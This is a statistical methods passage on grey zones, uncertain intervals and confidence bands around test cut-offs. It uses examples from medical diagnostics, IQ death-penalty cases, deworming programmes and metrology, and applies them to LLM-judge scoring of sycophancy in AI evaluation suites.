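| 2 SD | 0.92 | 31% | 14% |
| 3 SD | 0.98 | 4% | 0% |

The same calculation shows how much the zone can shrink with better measurement. Suppose the two groups' averages are 2 SD apart and a fifth of the variance within each group is measurement error (invented numbers). Eliminating that error would reduce the undecided share from 31% to 23%, with the rest due to real overlap between the groups.

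The 95% targets for sensitivity and specificity apply to everyone tested, including those who score in the zone. Greiner and colleagues, quoted in Landsheer's *Interval of Uncertainty* (2016), wrongly claim that the method guarantees 95% sensitivity and specificity if users only consider results outside the zone. Suppose that of 100 non-cases, 5 score above the upper cut-off, 65 are in the zone and 30 score below the lower cut-off. Only 35 get a verdict, and 5 of those are false positives, so specificity among the decided non-cases is 86%.

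### Coste and Pouchot's grey zone

A doctor who sees a positive result wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't give this probability. Coste and Pouchot's method starts from it. The user estimates the pre-test probability, often the prevalence of the disease among similar patients, and decides how high or low the probability must be after the test to rule the disease in or out. Bayes' theorem then gives the strength of evidence the test must supply.

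The calculation is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), and

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times as common that result is among cases as among non-cases. It equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive result (LR+) and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative result (LR−).

Suppose the prevalence is 10% and the user wants a probability of at least 0.95 after a positive result and at most 0.05 after a negative one:

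- The pre-test odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9.
- A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so LR+ must be at least 19 × 9 = 171.
- A probability of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19, so LR− can be at most 9 / 19 = 0.47.

Solving the two likelihood-ratio formulas together gives a minimum sensitivity of 0.53 and a minimum specificity of 0.997. The requirements are so lopsided because a probability of 10% is already close to 5% but far from 95%. They change quickly with prevalence, as Landsheer's figures show:

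| Prevalence | Required LR+ | Required LR− | Minimum sensitivity | Minimum specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.997 |
| 20% | 76 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.990 |
| 30% | 44 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.980 |
| 50% | 19 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.53 |

As in two-graph ROC, the user then places the lower cut-off where sensitivity reaches its minimum and the upper cut-off where specificity does.

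The two probabilities don't have to be symmetrical. For iron deficiency in children, Coste and Pouchot assumed a prevalence of 10%. They accepted a 0.7 probability of deficiency after a positive result, because treating a healthy child has few side effects, but required a probability of at most 0.001 after a negative one, because missing a real deficiency is serious. These choices require an LR+ of at least 21 and an LR− of at most 0.009. The blood marker didn't separate deficient from healthy children well enough to meet these requirements for most of them, and 88% of the 210 children fell in the grey zone.

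### Landsheer's uncertain interval

Both methods identify scores that are good enough for a verdict and leave the rest undecided. Landsheer (2016) instead identifies the least informative scores. The distributions for cases and non-cases usually cross at some score. That score is equally likely in either group, so it provides no information about which group a person belongs to.

The uncertain interval extends on both sides of this point. To set its width, the user treats the crossing point as a single cut-off and calculates sensitivity and specificity only for people inside the interval. The interval can widen until these two values reach a low preset limit, which is 0.55 by default, where 0.5 would be chance. On the iron deficiency data, the interval contained 39% of the children, compared with 72% for two-graph ROC.

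The user can't choose how accurate the remaining verdicts will be. These verdicts will be more accurate than with a single cut-off, because the interval removes the scores with the most errors, but they may still not be accurate enough.

### The three methods on the same data

Landsheer (2018) compared the methods on a blood marker, creatine kinase, for detecting women who carry the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The sample had 75 carriers and 134 non-carriers, and the marker had an AUC of 0.87. Two-graph ROC used targets of 95%, Coste and Pouchot's method used post-test probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the uncertain interval used a preset value of 0.6.

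In the next table, accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, and yield is the share of all the women who got a correct verdict.

| Method | Undecided | Accuracy (published) | Yield (published) | Accuracy (corrected) | Yield (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 0% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Two-graph ROC | 53% | 89% | 42% | 89% | 42% |
| Coste and Pouchot's grey zone | 42% | 89% | 51% | 91% | 53% |
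| Uncertain interval | 20% | 85% | 68% | 89% | 71% |

The corrected columns are needed because Landsheer's paper appears to swap sensitivity and specificity for the last two methods. For Coste and Pouchot's zone, it reports a specificity of 0.85 among women with a verdict. But about half of the non-carriers got a verdict, and fewer than 3% of all non-carriers were false positives, so the specificity should be about 0.95. The corrected figures are approximate, but they favour the uncertain interval more than the published ones do.

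A grey zone also leaves many cases undecided that a single cut-off would have classified correctly. Per 100 women, a single cut-off misclassifies 17 and two-graph ROC misclassifies 5. Two-graph ROC avoids those 12 errors by leaving 53 women undecided, about 41 of whom the single cut-off would have got right. The uncertain interval avoids 8 errors and leaves 20 women undecided, or 2.5 for each error avoided, compared with 4.4 for two-graph ROC.

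Landsheer invented the uncertain interval, and the comparison depends partly on the settings, since stricter values for the interval or looser targets for the other two methods would have changed the share of cases left undecided. Still, the uncertain interval should generally avoid more errors per undecided case, because it covers the scores where a single cut-off is most often wrong. It makes sense when further testing is expensive. When a wrong verdict is much worse than no verdict, a developer will want one of the stricter methods.

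Coste and Pouchot's method also missed its target probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 here. Landsheer puts the achieved probabilities at 0.90 and 0.07. The method calculates LR+ with the sensitivity at the lower cut-off, but fewer cases score above the upper one, so a positive verdict is weaker evidence than the calculated LR+ indicates. A developer who uses the method should check the probabilities that the finished zone achieves.

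### A zone in clinical use

Testing for coeliac disease, in which gluten triggers the immune system to damage the gut, can have three outcomes: no diagnosis, a biopsy, or a diagnosis without a biopsy. Doctors used to confirm the diagnosis with a biopsy. European guidelines now let them skip it in children with typical symptoms if an antibody level is more than ten times the upper limit of normal and further tests support the diagnosis.

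Wolf, Hasenclever and colleagues (2014), in *Antibodies in the Diagnosis of Coeliac Disease*, tested this cut-off on 1,071 children who had all had a biopsy. A level of at least ten times the limit counted as positive, a level below the limit counted as negative, and anything in between required a biopsy. These are the results for the 1,044 children without a known deficiency of IgA, the class of antibody that the test measures:

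| | One cut-off, at the limit | Two cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Coeliac children with a positive result | 342 | 310 |
| Other children with a positive result | 19 | 2 |
| Coeliac children with a negative result | 10 | 10 |
| Other children with a negative result | 673 | 673 |
| Undecided | 0 | 49 |

Using two cut-offs left only 5% of the children undecided and removed 17 of the 19 false positives. Removing false positives matters most where the disease is uncommon. At a prevalence of 10%, about 80% of positive results would be correct with one cut-off and 97% with two.

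The test performs so well because it separates the groups far better than creatine kinase does, though Wolf and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the test kits they used. Even so, a zone can't catch errors that produce extreme scores. Of the 376 children with coeliac disease, 24 had an IgA deficiency, and all 24 scored far below the lower cut-off. Wolf and colleagues addressed this problem with a second antibody from a different class. A similar error can occur when a judge's rubric doesn't describe some form of sycophancy. The judge may give that form a 1, and the transcript will then fall outside the zone.

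Questionnaires are closer to trait scores. van Wijk, Muller and Andrews (2026), in *Clinical utility and psychometric validity of the International Adjustment Disorder Questionnaire*, applied a grey zone to a severity score, from 0 to 24, for how badly people are coping with a stressful event. Among 653 South African employees, the best single cut-off was 8.5, with sensitivity and specificity both about 91%. With targets of 95% for both, scores above 7 meant closer monitoring and scores above 10 meant urgent attention, so the grey zone contained scores of 8, 9 and 10.

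This zone may be less accurate than it looks. The questionnaire has its own rule for identifying probable cases, which uses the same symptom answers as the severity score. The reported sensitivity is more consistent with the 86 cases identified by that rule than with the 84 that psychologists diagnosed in interviews, so the questionnaire seems to have partly served as its own reference standard. A developer would make the same mistake by using the judge's scores to help decide which transcripts are truly sycophantic.

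### Building a zone for transcript scores

To build a zone for a judge's scores, a developer needs transcripts that careful people have labelled as cases or non-cases without seeing the scores. Suppose they labelled 100 transcripts as cases of sycophancy and 400 as non-cases. All numbers in this example are invented. For each score, the likelihood ratio is the share of cases with that score divided by the share of non-cases with it. The last two columns show the probability that a transcript with that score is a case when 10% or 30% of all transcripts are cases.

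| Judge's score | Cases (of 100) | Non-cases (of 400) | Likelihood ratio | Probability at 10% prevalence | Probability at 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 2 | 300 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 4 | 3 | 40 | 0.3 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 6 | 28 | 0.9 | 9% | 27% |
| 6 | 12 | 16 | 3 | 25% | 56% |
| 7 | 19 | 10 | 7.6 | 46% | 77% |
| 8 | 23 | 4 | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| 9–10 | 35 | 2 | 70 | 89% | 97% |

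Two-graph ROC with 95% targets for sensitivity and specificity puts scores of 5 and 6 in the grey zone, because 95% of cases score at least 5 and 96% of non-cases score below 7. The uncertain interval method would give a narrower zone centred on 5, a score that cases and non-cases get about equally often.

Coste and Pouchot's method works poorly here. At 10% prevalence, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it requires an LR+ of 171, but even scores of 9 and 10 reach only 70. It also clears every transcript that scores 7 or lower, because only 4.5% of that group are cases. However, 46% of the transcripts that score exactly 7 are cases, and the many transcripts that score 1 to 3 bring the group's average down.

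A better approach is to apply the required probabilities to each score separately. Shinkins and colleagues note that researchers have recommended separate likelihood ratios for several ranges of a test, because these preserve more information. Suppose the developer clears a transcript when its probability of being a case is below 5% and counts it as a case when that probability is above 70%. At 10% prevalence, the grey zone covers scores from 5 to 7.

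With a grey zone, the developer reports the elicitation rate as a range. In the running example, 12 of 100 transcripts scored 7 or higher. Suppose five of them scored exactly 7 and another six transcripts scored 5 or 6. Then 7 transcripts are clear cases and 11 are undecided, so the elicitation rate is between 7% and 18%. The 10% intervention cut-off lies within that range, so the developer would need better evidence about the 11 undecided transcripts before acting.

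### How many labels does it take?

The zone can be no more reliable than the labels used to set it. In the invented data, the likelihood ratio of 23 for a score of 8 depends on only 4 non-cases with that score. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of non-cases that score 8 runs from 0.4% to 2.5%. Even if the share of cases that score 8 is exactly right, the chance that a transcript with that score is a case could be anywhere from 50% to 87%.

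Developers need far more data to show that a test meets strict requirements. An LR+ of 171 requires a specificity of at least 0.997, and to show that, a developer would need about 1,240 labelled non-cases with no false positives. Gupta and colleagues had only 40 labelled transcripts for Bloom.

Labelling transcripts at random is inefficient because most of them will be obvious non-cases. A developer can label a larger share of the transcripts that scored from 4 to 8, but must then weight the results to match how common each score is. Otherwise, borderline scores will seem more common than they are, which distorts sensitivity and specificity.

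Human labellers may be undecided too. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* explains that, under the STARD guidelines for reporting diagnostic studies, researchers should report how they handled indeterminate results on the reference standard as well as on the test. If two careful readers disagree about whether a transcript is sycophantic, putting the transcript in one column of the table hides their disagreement.

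### Zones for whole models

A developer could also build a grey zone for the overall scores of models. This requires some models known to have the trait and others known not to. Few models come with such a label, but developers can create labelled models by training or instructing them to be sycophantic. Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give such instructions for other behaviours.

One altered model per behaviour, as in their test, is far too few to set a grey zone. Suppose a developer makes eight sycophantic models and they all score above the lower cut-off. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of such models that would score below it still runs from 0% to 32%, so the developer can't claim a sensitivity of 95%.

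Deliberately altered models may also be too easy to detect. If their elicitation rates are 60–90% and those of ordinary models are 0–5% (invented numbers), the groups don't overlap, and both cut-offs could go almost anywhere in the gap. The developer would learn nothing about a model that scores 12%. The developer would need models with a mild version of the trait, perhaps from weaker instructions or less training, and a reason other than its score for calling each one a case.

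A grey zone makes sense when the score stands in for something else, such as the judgement of careful readers or harm to real users. If a case is instead defined as any model whose true elicitation rate is above 10%, the true scores of cases and non-cases don't overlap. All the uncertainty about whether a model is a case then comes from measurement, so a confidence band is the right tool.

### What if too many cases stay undecided?

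A zone that contains half of all results may be of little use. In *Clinical validation of a plasma-based antibody-free LC–MS method*, a study of a blood test for a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, the researchers accepted that only 87.5% of positive results and the same share of negative results would be right, partly to limit the number of undecided patients. Even so, 27% of patients fell in the zone.

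Relaxing the targets is the simplest way to shrink a grey zone, but it leads to more wrong verdicts. A better judge or a clearer rubric can shrink the zone without adding wrong verdicts, because it separates cases from non-cases more clearly.

If a strict grey zone contains most results, replacing it with a single cut-off would give all those cases a verdict and hide how unreliable many of the verdicts are, without making the test any stronger. How large a zone a developer can accept depends partly on what they can do with an undecided result, such as run a better test.

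### What if nobody knows the prevalence?

Coste and Pouchot's method needs a pre-test probability, which researchers often take from their own sample. For example, *Measurement of Uncertainty in Prediction of No-Reflow Phenomenon* studied 510 heart patients, 110 of whom still had poor blood flow after doctors reopened a blocked artery, so the researchers used a prevalence of 21.6%. They wanted 60% of positive results to be right, which requires an LR+ of about 5.5. In a hospital with a prevalence of 10%, only 38% of positive results would be right with the same LR+.

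The problem is worse for transcripts, because prevalence is what the suite is supposed to measure, and it differs between models. In the invented table of judge scores, the grey zone with limits of 5% and 70% was 5 to 7 at a prevalence of 10%, but it is 4 to 6 at 30%. A score of 7 is therefore undecided for a model with a prevalence of 10% but a clear case for a model with a prevalence of 30%.

Two-graph ROC and the uncertain interval avoid this by using only sensitivity and specificity, but how likely a verdict is to be right still depends on prevalence. The two-graph zone covers scores of 5 and 6, so scores of 7 or more count as cases. At 30% prevalence, 89% of these case verdicts would be right, but only 68% at 10% prevalence.

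As a practical solution, Wolf and colleagues fixed the cut-offs and calculated the range of prevalence over which the test met their standard. The standard required at least 95% of positive and negative results to be right, with the lower confidence bounds above 90%. A single cut-off met it for prevalences between 35% and 64%, and using a grey zone widened the range to between 9% and 64%.

A developer can do the same for a judge. In the invented example, suppose at least 80% of positive verdicts and at least 95% of negative ones must be right. The grey zone of scores 5 and 6 meets this standard if between 17% and 47% of transcripts are cases. It doesn't if the share is near a 10% intervention cut-off, where a developer would need to raise the upper transcript cut-off to 8. These calculations assume that the judge is equally accurate on every model's transcripts. Fiedler's work on calibration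 gives good reason to check that assumption.

### How undecided results can flatter a test

A test looks more accurate if researchers leave out its inconclusive results. Shinkins and colleagues illustrate this with a study of CT urography, a scan that can detect bladder cancer. The scan was inconclusive for 15% of patients. Among the other patients, 99% of positive results were correct. But patients with inconclusive scans would still need the invasive examination that follows a positive scan, because missing a cancer is so serious. Counting their scans as positive lowers the share of positive results that are correct to 58%, and specificity from 100% to 83%.

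The same happens in the invented judge data with a zone of 5 and 6:

| How the developer treats the 62 undecided transcripts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 94% | 96% |
| Counts them all as cases | 95% | 85% |
| Counts them all as wrong verdicts | 77% | 85% |

The EQUATOR Network describes a worst-case scenario in which every undecided result counts as an error. This is harsh, because an undecided result is usually less harmful than a wrong verdict, but it prevents a developer from improving a judge's apparent accuracy just by widening the grey zone. Counting undecided results as errors instead of leaving them out can make a large difference. *Performance characteristics of Fungitell STAT™* (D'Ordine, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) compared a new blood test for fungal infections with an established one. The tests agreed on 99% of positive samples when the researchers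 left out indeterminate results, but on only 74% when they counted those results as disagreements.

Leaving out grey-zone results can also change how common the trait being tested for is among the people who remain. In Landsheer's muscular dystrophy data, 36% of all the women were carriers, compared with 52% of those whose results fell outside the two-graph ROC grey zone. A predictive value calculated only from the women outside the grey zone therefore doesn't apply to the whole group.

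Many medical studies don't give readers enough information to notice any of this. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic accuracy and found that only 35% adequately reported whether there were inconclusive results. AI developers can avoid the problem by publishing the six-cell table that Simel's group proposed. For the invented judge, it would look like this:

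| Judge's score | Cases | Non-cases |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 77 | 16 |
| 5–6 (undecided) | 18 | 44 |
| 4 or less | 5 | 340 |

A reader can use these six numbers to calculate accuracy however the undecided transcripts are counted. The judge gives a verdict on 88% of the transcripts and is right about 95% of those, so it judges only 83% of the whole set correctly.

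## How wide should a confidence band around a cut-off be?

A confidence band marks the scores that are too close to a cut-off for a firm verdict. If the cut-off is c, the band runs from c − z × SEM to c + z × SEM, where SEM is the standard error of measurement and z is the number of SEMs on each side. A model that scores above the band fails, one that scores below it passes, and one inside it gets neither verdict. The band's width approaches zero as the SEM does, whereas a grey zone between overlapping groups can remain even when measurement is perfect.

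In the running example (all numbers invented), the cut-off is 10% and the SEM at 10% is 3 points with 100 rollouts. With z = 1.645, the band runs from 5.1% to 14.9%. The observed score of 12% is inside the band, so the developer can't yet say whether the model should pass. With 400 rollouts spread over four system prompts, the SEM is 1.8 points and the band runs from 7.0% to 13.0%, which still includes 12%.

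The value of z, the band's half-width in SEMs, determines how often measurement error leads to a wrong verdict. If errors are normally distributed and z is 1.645, a model whose true score is exactly at the cut-off has a 5% chance of scoring above the band and a 5% chance of scoring below it. The chance of a wrong verdict is lower for models whose true scores are further from the cut-off.

| z | Band with 100 rollouts (invented) | Highest chance of a wrong pass, or of a wrong fail |
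|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 7.0% to 13.0% | 16% |
| 1.28 | 6.2% to 13.8% | 10% |
| 1.645 | 5.1% to 14.9% | 5% |
| 1.96 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 2.5% |
| 2.58 | 2.3% to 17.7% | 0.5% |

These percentages are approximate because case counts are whole numbers. With z = 1.645, a model passes with 5 cases or fewer and fails with 15 or more. Under the exact binomial distribution, a model with a true rate of 10% passes 5.8% of the time and fails 7.3% of the time. To keep both rates below 5%, the developer would have to treat 5 to 15 cases as uncertain.

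The next table shows the exact results for the band from 5.1% to 14.9%.

| True rate (invented) | Passes | Stays in the band | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| 8% | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 12% | 2% | 77% | 22% |
| 15% | 0% | 46% | 54% |
| 20% | 0% | 8% | 92% |

With a single cut-off, a model at 12% wrongly passes 33% of the time. The band reduces this to about 2%, but also reduces the chance of a correct fail from 67% to 22%. With the band, the developer usually learns only that the model is near the cut-off.

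### A band around the cut-off or an interval around the score?

A developer could draw an interval around the observed score, instead of a band around the cut-off, and check whether it contains the cut-off. If the SEM is the same at every score, the two methods always give the same verdict, because either way the developer is checking whether the score and the cut-off are within z SEMs of each other.

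For an elicitation rate, however, the SEM grows as the rate rises towards 50%, so an interval that uses the SEM at the observed score can give a different result from the band.

| Cases in 100 rollouts (invented) | Interval around the score | Verdict from the interval | Verdict from the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.1% to 9.9% | Pass | Uncertain |
| 12 | 6.7% to 17.3% | Uncertain | Uncertain |
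| 15 | 9.1% to 20.9% | Uncertain | Fail |

The band around the cut-off is a better guide than an interval based on the SEM at the observed score. Before passing a model, the developer wants to know whether a model whose true score is at the cut-off could easily have scored this low, which depends on the SEM at the cut-off. If the developer uses the SEM at the observed score instead, a model that happens to produce only 6 cases benefits from luck twice, because it gets both a low score and a small estimated error. The Wilson interval avoids this problem because, at the same z, it contains the cut-off exactly when the observed score is inside the band.

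A developer can also publish the band before running the suite, because it depends only on the cut-off and the design of the test.

The SEM must be for the same kind of score as the cut-off. Lee and Harris stress that testers should report error on the scale they use for decisions, because changing the scale can alter the results markedly. For example, testers can't use an SEM of 0.2 points for the average presence score to set the width of a band around a 10% elicitation rate.

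### Guard bands

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a related method for deciding whether a product meets a specification. The standard guide, JCGM 106 (2012) from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, distinguishes the tolerance limit, which the true value must not exceed, from the acceptance limit, which the inspector applies to the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band.

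Suppose a part must be no longer than 100 mm. In guarded acceptance, an inspector accepts only parts that measure 99.9 mm or less, and so rarely accepts one that is too long but rejects some good ones. In guarded rejection, the inspector moves the limit to 100.1 mm and rejects a part only when it is very likely to be too long, so more parts that are too long get through.

A developer can do the same with the 10% cut-off. Lowering the limit to 5.1% protects against passing a model that should fail, and raising it to 14.9% protects against failing a model that should pass. The table shows the chance of a wrong verdict with 100 rollouts under each rule.

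| True rate (invented) | Correct verdict | Limit at 10% | Limit at 5.1% | Limit at 14.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pass | 1% | 38% | 0% |
| 8% | Pass | 18% | 82% | 1% |
| 12% | Fail | 33% | 2% | 78% |
| 15% | Fail | 10% | 0% | 46% |

The stricter limit nearly eliminates wrong passes, but a model with a true rate of 8% now fails 82% of the time. With the more lenient limit, a model with a true rate of 15%, well above what the developer wanted to allow, passes almost half the time. A guard band can't reduce both kinds of error at once, because it moves the limit without making the measurement more precise.

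Metrologists often set the guard band at two standard uncertainties, the equivalent of two SEMs. In the running example, this would move the stricter limit to 4%. A developer who uses both limits and withholds a verdict on scores between them has created a confidence band.

### What testing standards require

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three professional associations, require educational testers to report the standard error of measurement (SEM) near each cut score. Where possible, testers should also report the SEM at several other score levels, unless they have evidence that it is constant. Lee and Harris cite the 2014 edition of the *Standards* as the current one.

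This requires testers to report the error, but it doesn't set how many SEMs to allow on each side of the cut-off or what to do with a candidate inside the band. Lee and Harris also complain that the measurement literature has concentrated on reliability coefficients and given too little attention to conditional SEMs. An AI developer's equivalent report would give the intervention cut-off, the SEM at that cut-off and the sources of error that the SEM includes.

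### IQ scores and the death penalty

The US Supreme Court has ruled on a band around a cut-off that can decide whether a prisoner is executed. In 2002, it barred the execution of people with intellectual disability but left states to define the condition. Florida required an IQ score of 70 or below before a prisoner could present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall, the prisoner in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), had scored 71.

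According to *Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement Error, and the Death Penalty*, Hall asked Florida's courts for a band of values centred on 70 to take account of the SEM. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour by five votes to four. It described an IQ score as a range, for example five points on either side of the recorded score, and held that a prisoner whose score is within the margin of error must be able to present other evidence. With a constant SEM, the Court's range around the score is equivalent to Hall's band around the cut-off.

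The ruling didn't specify how many SEMs the range should cover. This mattered in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), a Supreme Court case about Joseph Clifton Smith, a prisoner on death row in Alabama. Smith scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. For one of the 74s, the 95% interval ran from 70 to 79 and the 90% interval from 71 to 78. Alabama's cut-off is also 70, so whether this score is clearly above it depends on which of these two common confidence levels is used.

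A federal district court found that Smith's IQ scores didn't settle whether he was intellectually disabled. After considering other evidence, including his school records and how well he coped with daily life, it concluded that he was. An appeals court upheld that decision. The Supreme Court then agreed to consider how courts should assess several IQ scores together, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case without an answer, so the lower courts' decision in Smith's favour stands. Four justices dissented, and The New Republic inferred a 5–4 split, though the Court didn't announce a vote. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) notes, the Court still hasn't resolved whether and how states may consider scores from multiple tests.

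Alabama suggested several ways to combine the scores, including the average, the median and the overlap between their error ranges. The choice affects how wide the band should be. Smith's average was 74.6. If we treat five points as two SEMs, the SEM of one score is 2.5 points and the band around 70 runs from 65 to 75, which includes 74.6. But if the errors in the five tests are independent, the SEM of the average is 1.1 points and the band runs from about 67.8 to 72.2, which puts Smith's average clearly above the cut-off.

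The calculation depends heavily on the errors in different scores being independent. In *Hall*, the Court warned that a flawed test, or one administered in a consistently flawed way, can repeatedly produce similar scores. Averaging doesn't remove such an error. The calculation also covers only the IQ score, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported the dismissal, argued that medical experts don't diagnose intellectual disability from IQ scores alone.

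Courts could also make the opposite mistake and let the lowest score decide. Justice Clarence Thomas objected to an earlier appeals court opinion in Smith's case that seemed to do this. Suppose someone has a true IQ of 78 and each test has an SEM of 2.5 points (invented numbers). The chance of scoring below 75 is 12% on a single test, but 46% on at least one of five independent tests. If a court looks only at the lowest of five scores, a band designed for one score will therefore include many more people whose true IQ is well above the cut-off.

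### A laboratory test with one cut-off

A wide band can include many routine results, which gives a laboratory a reason not to use one. EsoGuard is a test for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. It measures methylation, a type of chemical tag, on two genes, *VIM* and *CCNA1*. A sample is positive if methylation is above 1% for *VIM* or above 0.5% for *CCNA1*.

In *Analytical Validation of a DNA Methylation Biomarker Test*, Ghosal, Verma and colleagues (2024) calculated a 95% zone around each cut-off. A band doesn't have to be symmetrical. The zone for *VIM* ran from 0.58% to 1.95%, extending further above the cut-off than below it. It contained 12.2% of the 2,617 samples they checked, all of which the laboratory had already tested.

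They decided against reporting an "indeterminate" result, partly because only 1.7% of samples were in the zones for both genes. This figure probably understates the problem, because either gene can make a sample positive. If *VIM* is close to 1%, a clearly positive *CCNA1* settles the result, but a clearly negative one leaves it dependent on *VIM*.

In a separate group of 93 samples from patients who had also had an endoscopy, 30 were in at least one zone. The test was wrong about 13 of those 30, with 12 false positives and one false negative. The patients appear to be the same as in a company study with 17 errors in total. If so, the zones contained about a third of the samples but 13 of the 17 errors.

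Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a doctor couldn't act on an indeterminate result, and that a false positive only leads to an endoscopy, which would reveal the mistake. These arguments are reasonable for a screening test, but they don't make the borderline results more accurate. All the researchers also work for the company that sells the test or for its affiliates.

The study's repeatability test shows how easily a laboratory can miss this problem. Ten samples got the same verdict every time, but the positive ones had average *VIM* levels of at least 2.4%, above the top of the zone, and the negative ones were at or near zero. When the laboratory compared a new version of the test with the old one, 3 of 77 samples changed verdict, all with *VIM* levels between 1.1% and 1.2%. Likewise, a developer who checks a suite's repeatability only on models that score 1% and 60% will learn little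 about how repeatable the result is for a model that scores 12%.

### Deworming programmes and the 10% rule

Programmes to control intestinal worms face almost the same kind of decision as someone comparing a model's elicitation rate with an intervention cut-off. Health workers test a sample of people and use the infection rate to decide how often to hand out deworming drugs. The World Health Organization's thresholds include 2%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The test can be wrong about a person, just as a judge can be wrong about a transcript.

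Levecke, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the required performance and the development of corresponding program decision rules*, worked out how reliable these decisions are. They first converted each threshold for the true infection rate into a number of positive tests, using the same formula that gives a judge's average observed rate and multiplying the result by the number of people tested.

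Suppose a programme has a treatment threshold of 2% prevalence and tests 1,000 people with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. If the true prevalence is exactly 2%, the expected number of positive tests is 212, of which 196 are false positives. A programme that compared the raw rate of positive tests with 2% would conclude that almost any population needed treatment.

The researchers then used the binomial distribution to calculate how often a survey of 500 people would lead to the wrong decision at a threshold of 50%.

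| True infection rate | Wrong decision | Perfect test | Test with 80% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Treats more often than necessary | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| 55% | Reduces treatment too early | 1.1% | 8.2% |

Levecke and colleagues allowed treatment to be reduced too early at most 5% of the time, because this can let infections return. They allowed unnecessary treatment up to 25% of the time, or 10% under a stricter standard. With the imperfect test and the 25% limit, decisions were unreliable when the true infection rate was between 47.2% and 55.8%, a range they call the grey zone.

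Their zone is a range of true rates, whereas a confidence band is a range of observed scores. The survey still classifies every population, but planners know that the result will be wrong too often if the true rate is in the zone. A better test narrows the zone, but even a perfect test doesn't eliminate it, because a survey of 500 people still has sampling error.

For the 10% rule in the running example, the same calculation gives an unreliable range of about 8.7% to 16.4%, assuming a perfect judge, 100 rollouts, and limits of 5% on wrong passes and 25% on wrong fails. The developer can therefore tell before testing that the suite won't reliably fail a model at 12%, which should fail.

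The limits on error can also determine the cut-off for the number of positive tests. Levecke and colleagues looked for cut-offs that would meet both limits at true rates of 45% and 55%, again with 500 people. Any cut-off from 233 to 257 positive results would work with a perfect test, but only 244 to 247 would work with the imperfect one. The simple conversion formula gives 250, so the programme has to continue treatment at a slightly lower count, as a guard band against stopping too early.

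### Why specificity matters most at a low cut-off

As with an LLM judge, false positives cause the most error when real cases are rare. Levecke and colleagues compared a test that never missed an infection but had a specificity of 60% with one that had no false positives but a sensitivity of 60%. At a threshold of 50%, the two tests had equally wide grey zones. At a threshold of 2%, the zone was about 8 percentage points wide for the test with poor specificity and about 3 for the test with poor sensitivity. The 8-point zone includes zero, so a programme using that test could keep treating a population with no infections.

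The researchers tried 1,681 combinations of sensitivity and specificity at six thresholds from 1% to 50%. Only 207 gave adequate decisions at all six, and all had a specificity of at least 94%. Sensitivity could be as low as 60% if specificity was high enough. Under the stricter limit on unnecessary treatment, 61 combinations remained, all with a specificity of at least 99%.

Better specificity also reduced the number of people a programme needed to test. A design with four thresholds required 301 people when sensitivity and specificity were both 96%. Perfect sensitivity reduced this to 285, while perfect specificity reduced it to 209. A developer with a cut-off of 10% or lower may similarly gain more from reducing a judge's false positives than from catching the few real cases it misses.

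These calculations assume that the 500 people are independent draws from one community. Real programmes sample several schools or villages, and people in the same place tend to have similar risks of infection. Levecke and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a model that separates variation between communities from variation within them.

### When the band is too narrow

Rollouts can also be clustered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suite has 20 scenarios with five rollouts each, and outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the elicitation rate is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as with 100 independent rollouts. The SEM at the cut-off rises from 3 points to 4.4, and the band widens from 5.1–14.9% to 2.7–17.3%.

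A band based on sampling error alone, like an interval based on it, becomes more misleading as a developer adds rollouts under a single system prompt, because the band narrows while the error from the choice of prompt stays the same. The next table uses the earlier hypothetical value of 2 points for that prompt error.

| Rollouts under one prompt (invented) | Band from sampling error alone | Band from both errors | Chance that a model exactly at the cut-off scores outside the narrower band |
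|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1% to 14.9% | 4.1% to 15.9% | 17% |
| 400 | 7.5% to 12.5% | 5.9% to 14.1% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% to 10.5% | 6.7% to 13.3% | 81% |

The last column should be 10% if z is 1.645. With 10,000 rollouts, a model exactly at the cut-off would get a confident verdict four times out of five, and the verdict would depend mostly on which prompt the developer chose.

### Why a wider band doesn't correct bias

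Bias is part of the true score, so neither the SEM nor the band includes it. Lee and Harris explain that if variance from bias enters a reliability calculation, it counts as true-score variance and makes reliability look higher. A judge that consistently overrates some models could appear more reliable while the SEM and the band stay the same.

The invented judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.96, so a model with a true rate of 8% gets an observed rate of 10.9% on average. With 100 rollouts, the model scores above the 5.1–14.9% band about one time in eight. With 10,000 rollouts, the band shrinks to 9.5–10.5%, and the model fails about nine times in ten even though it should pass.

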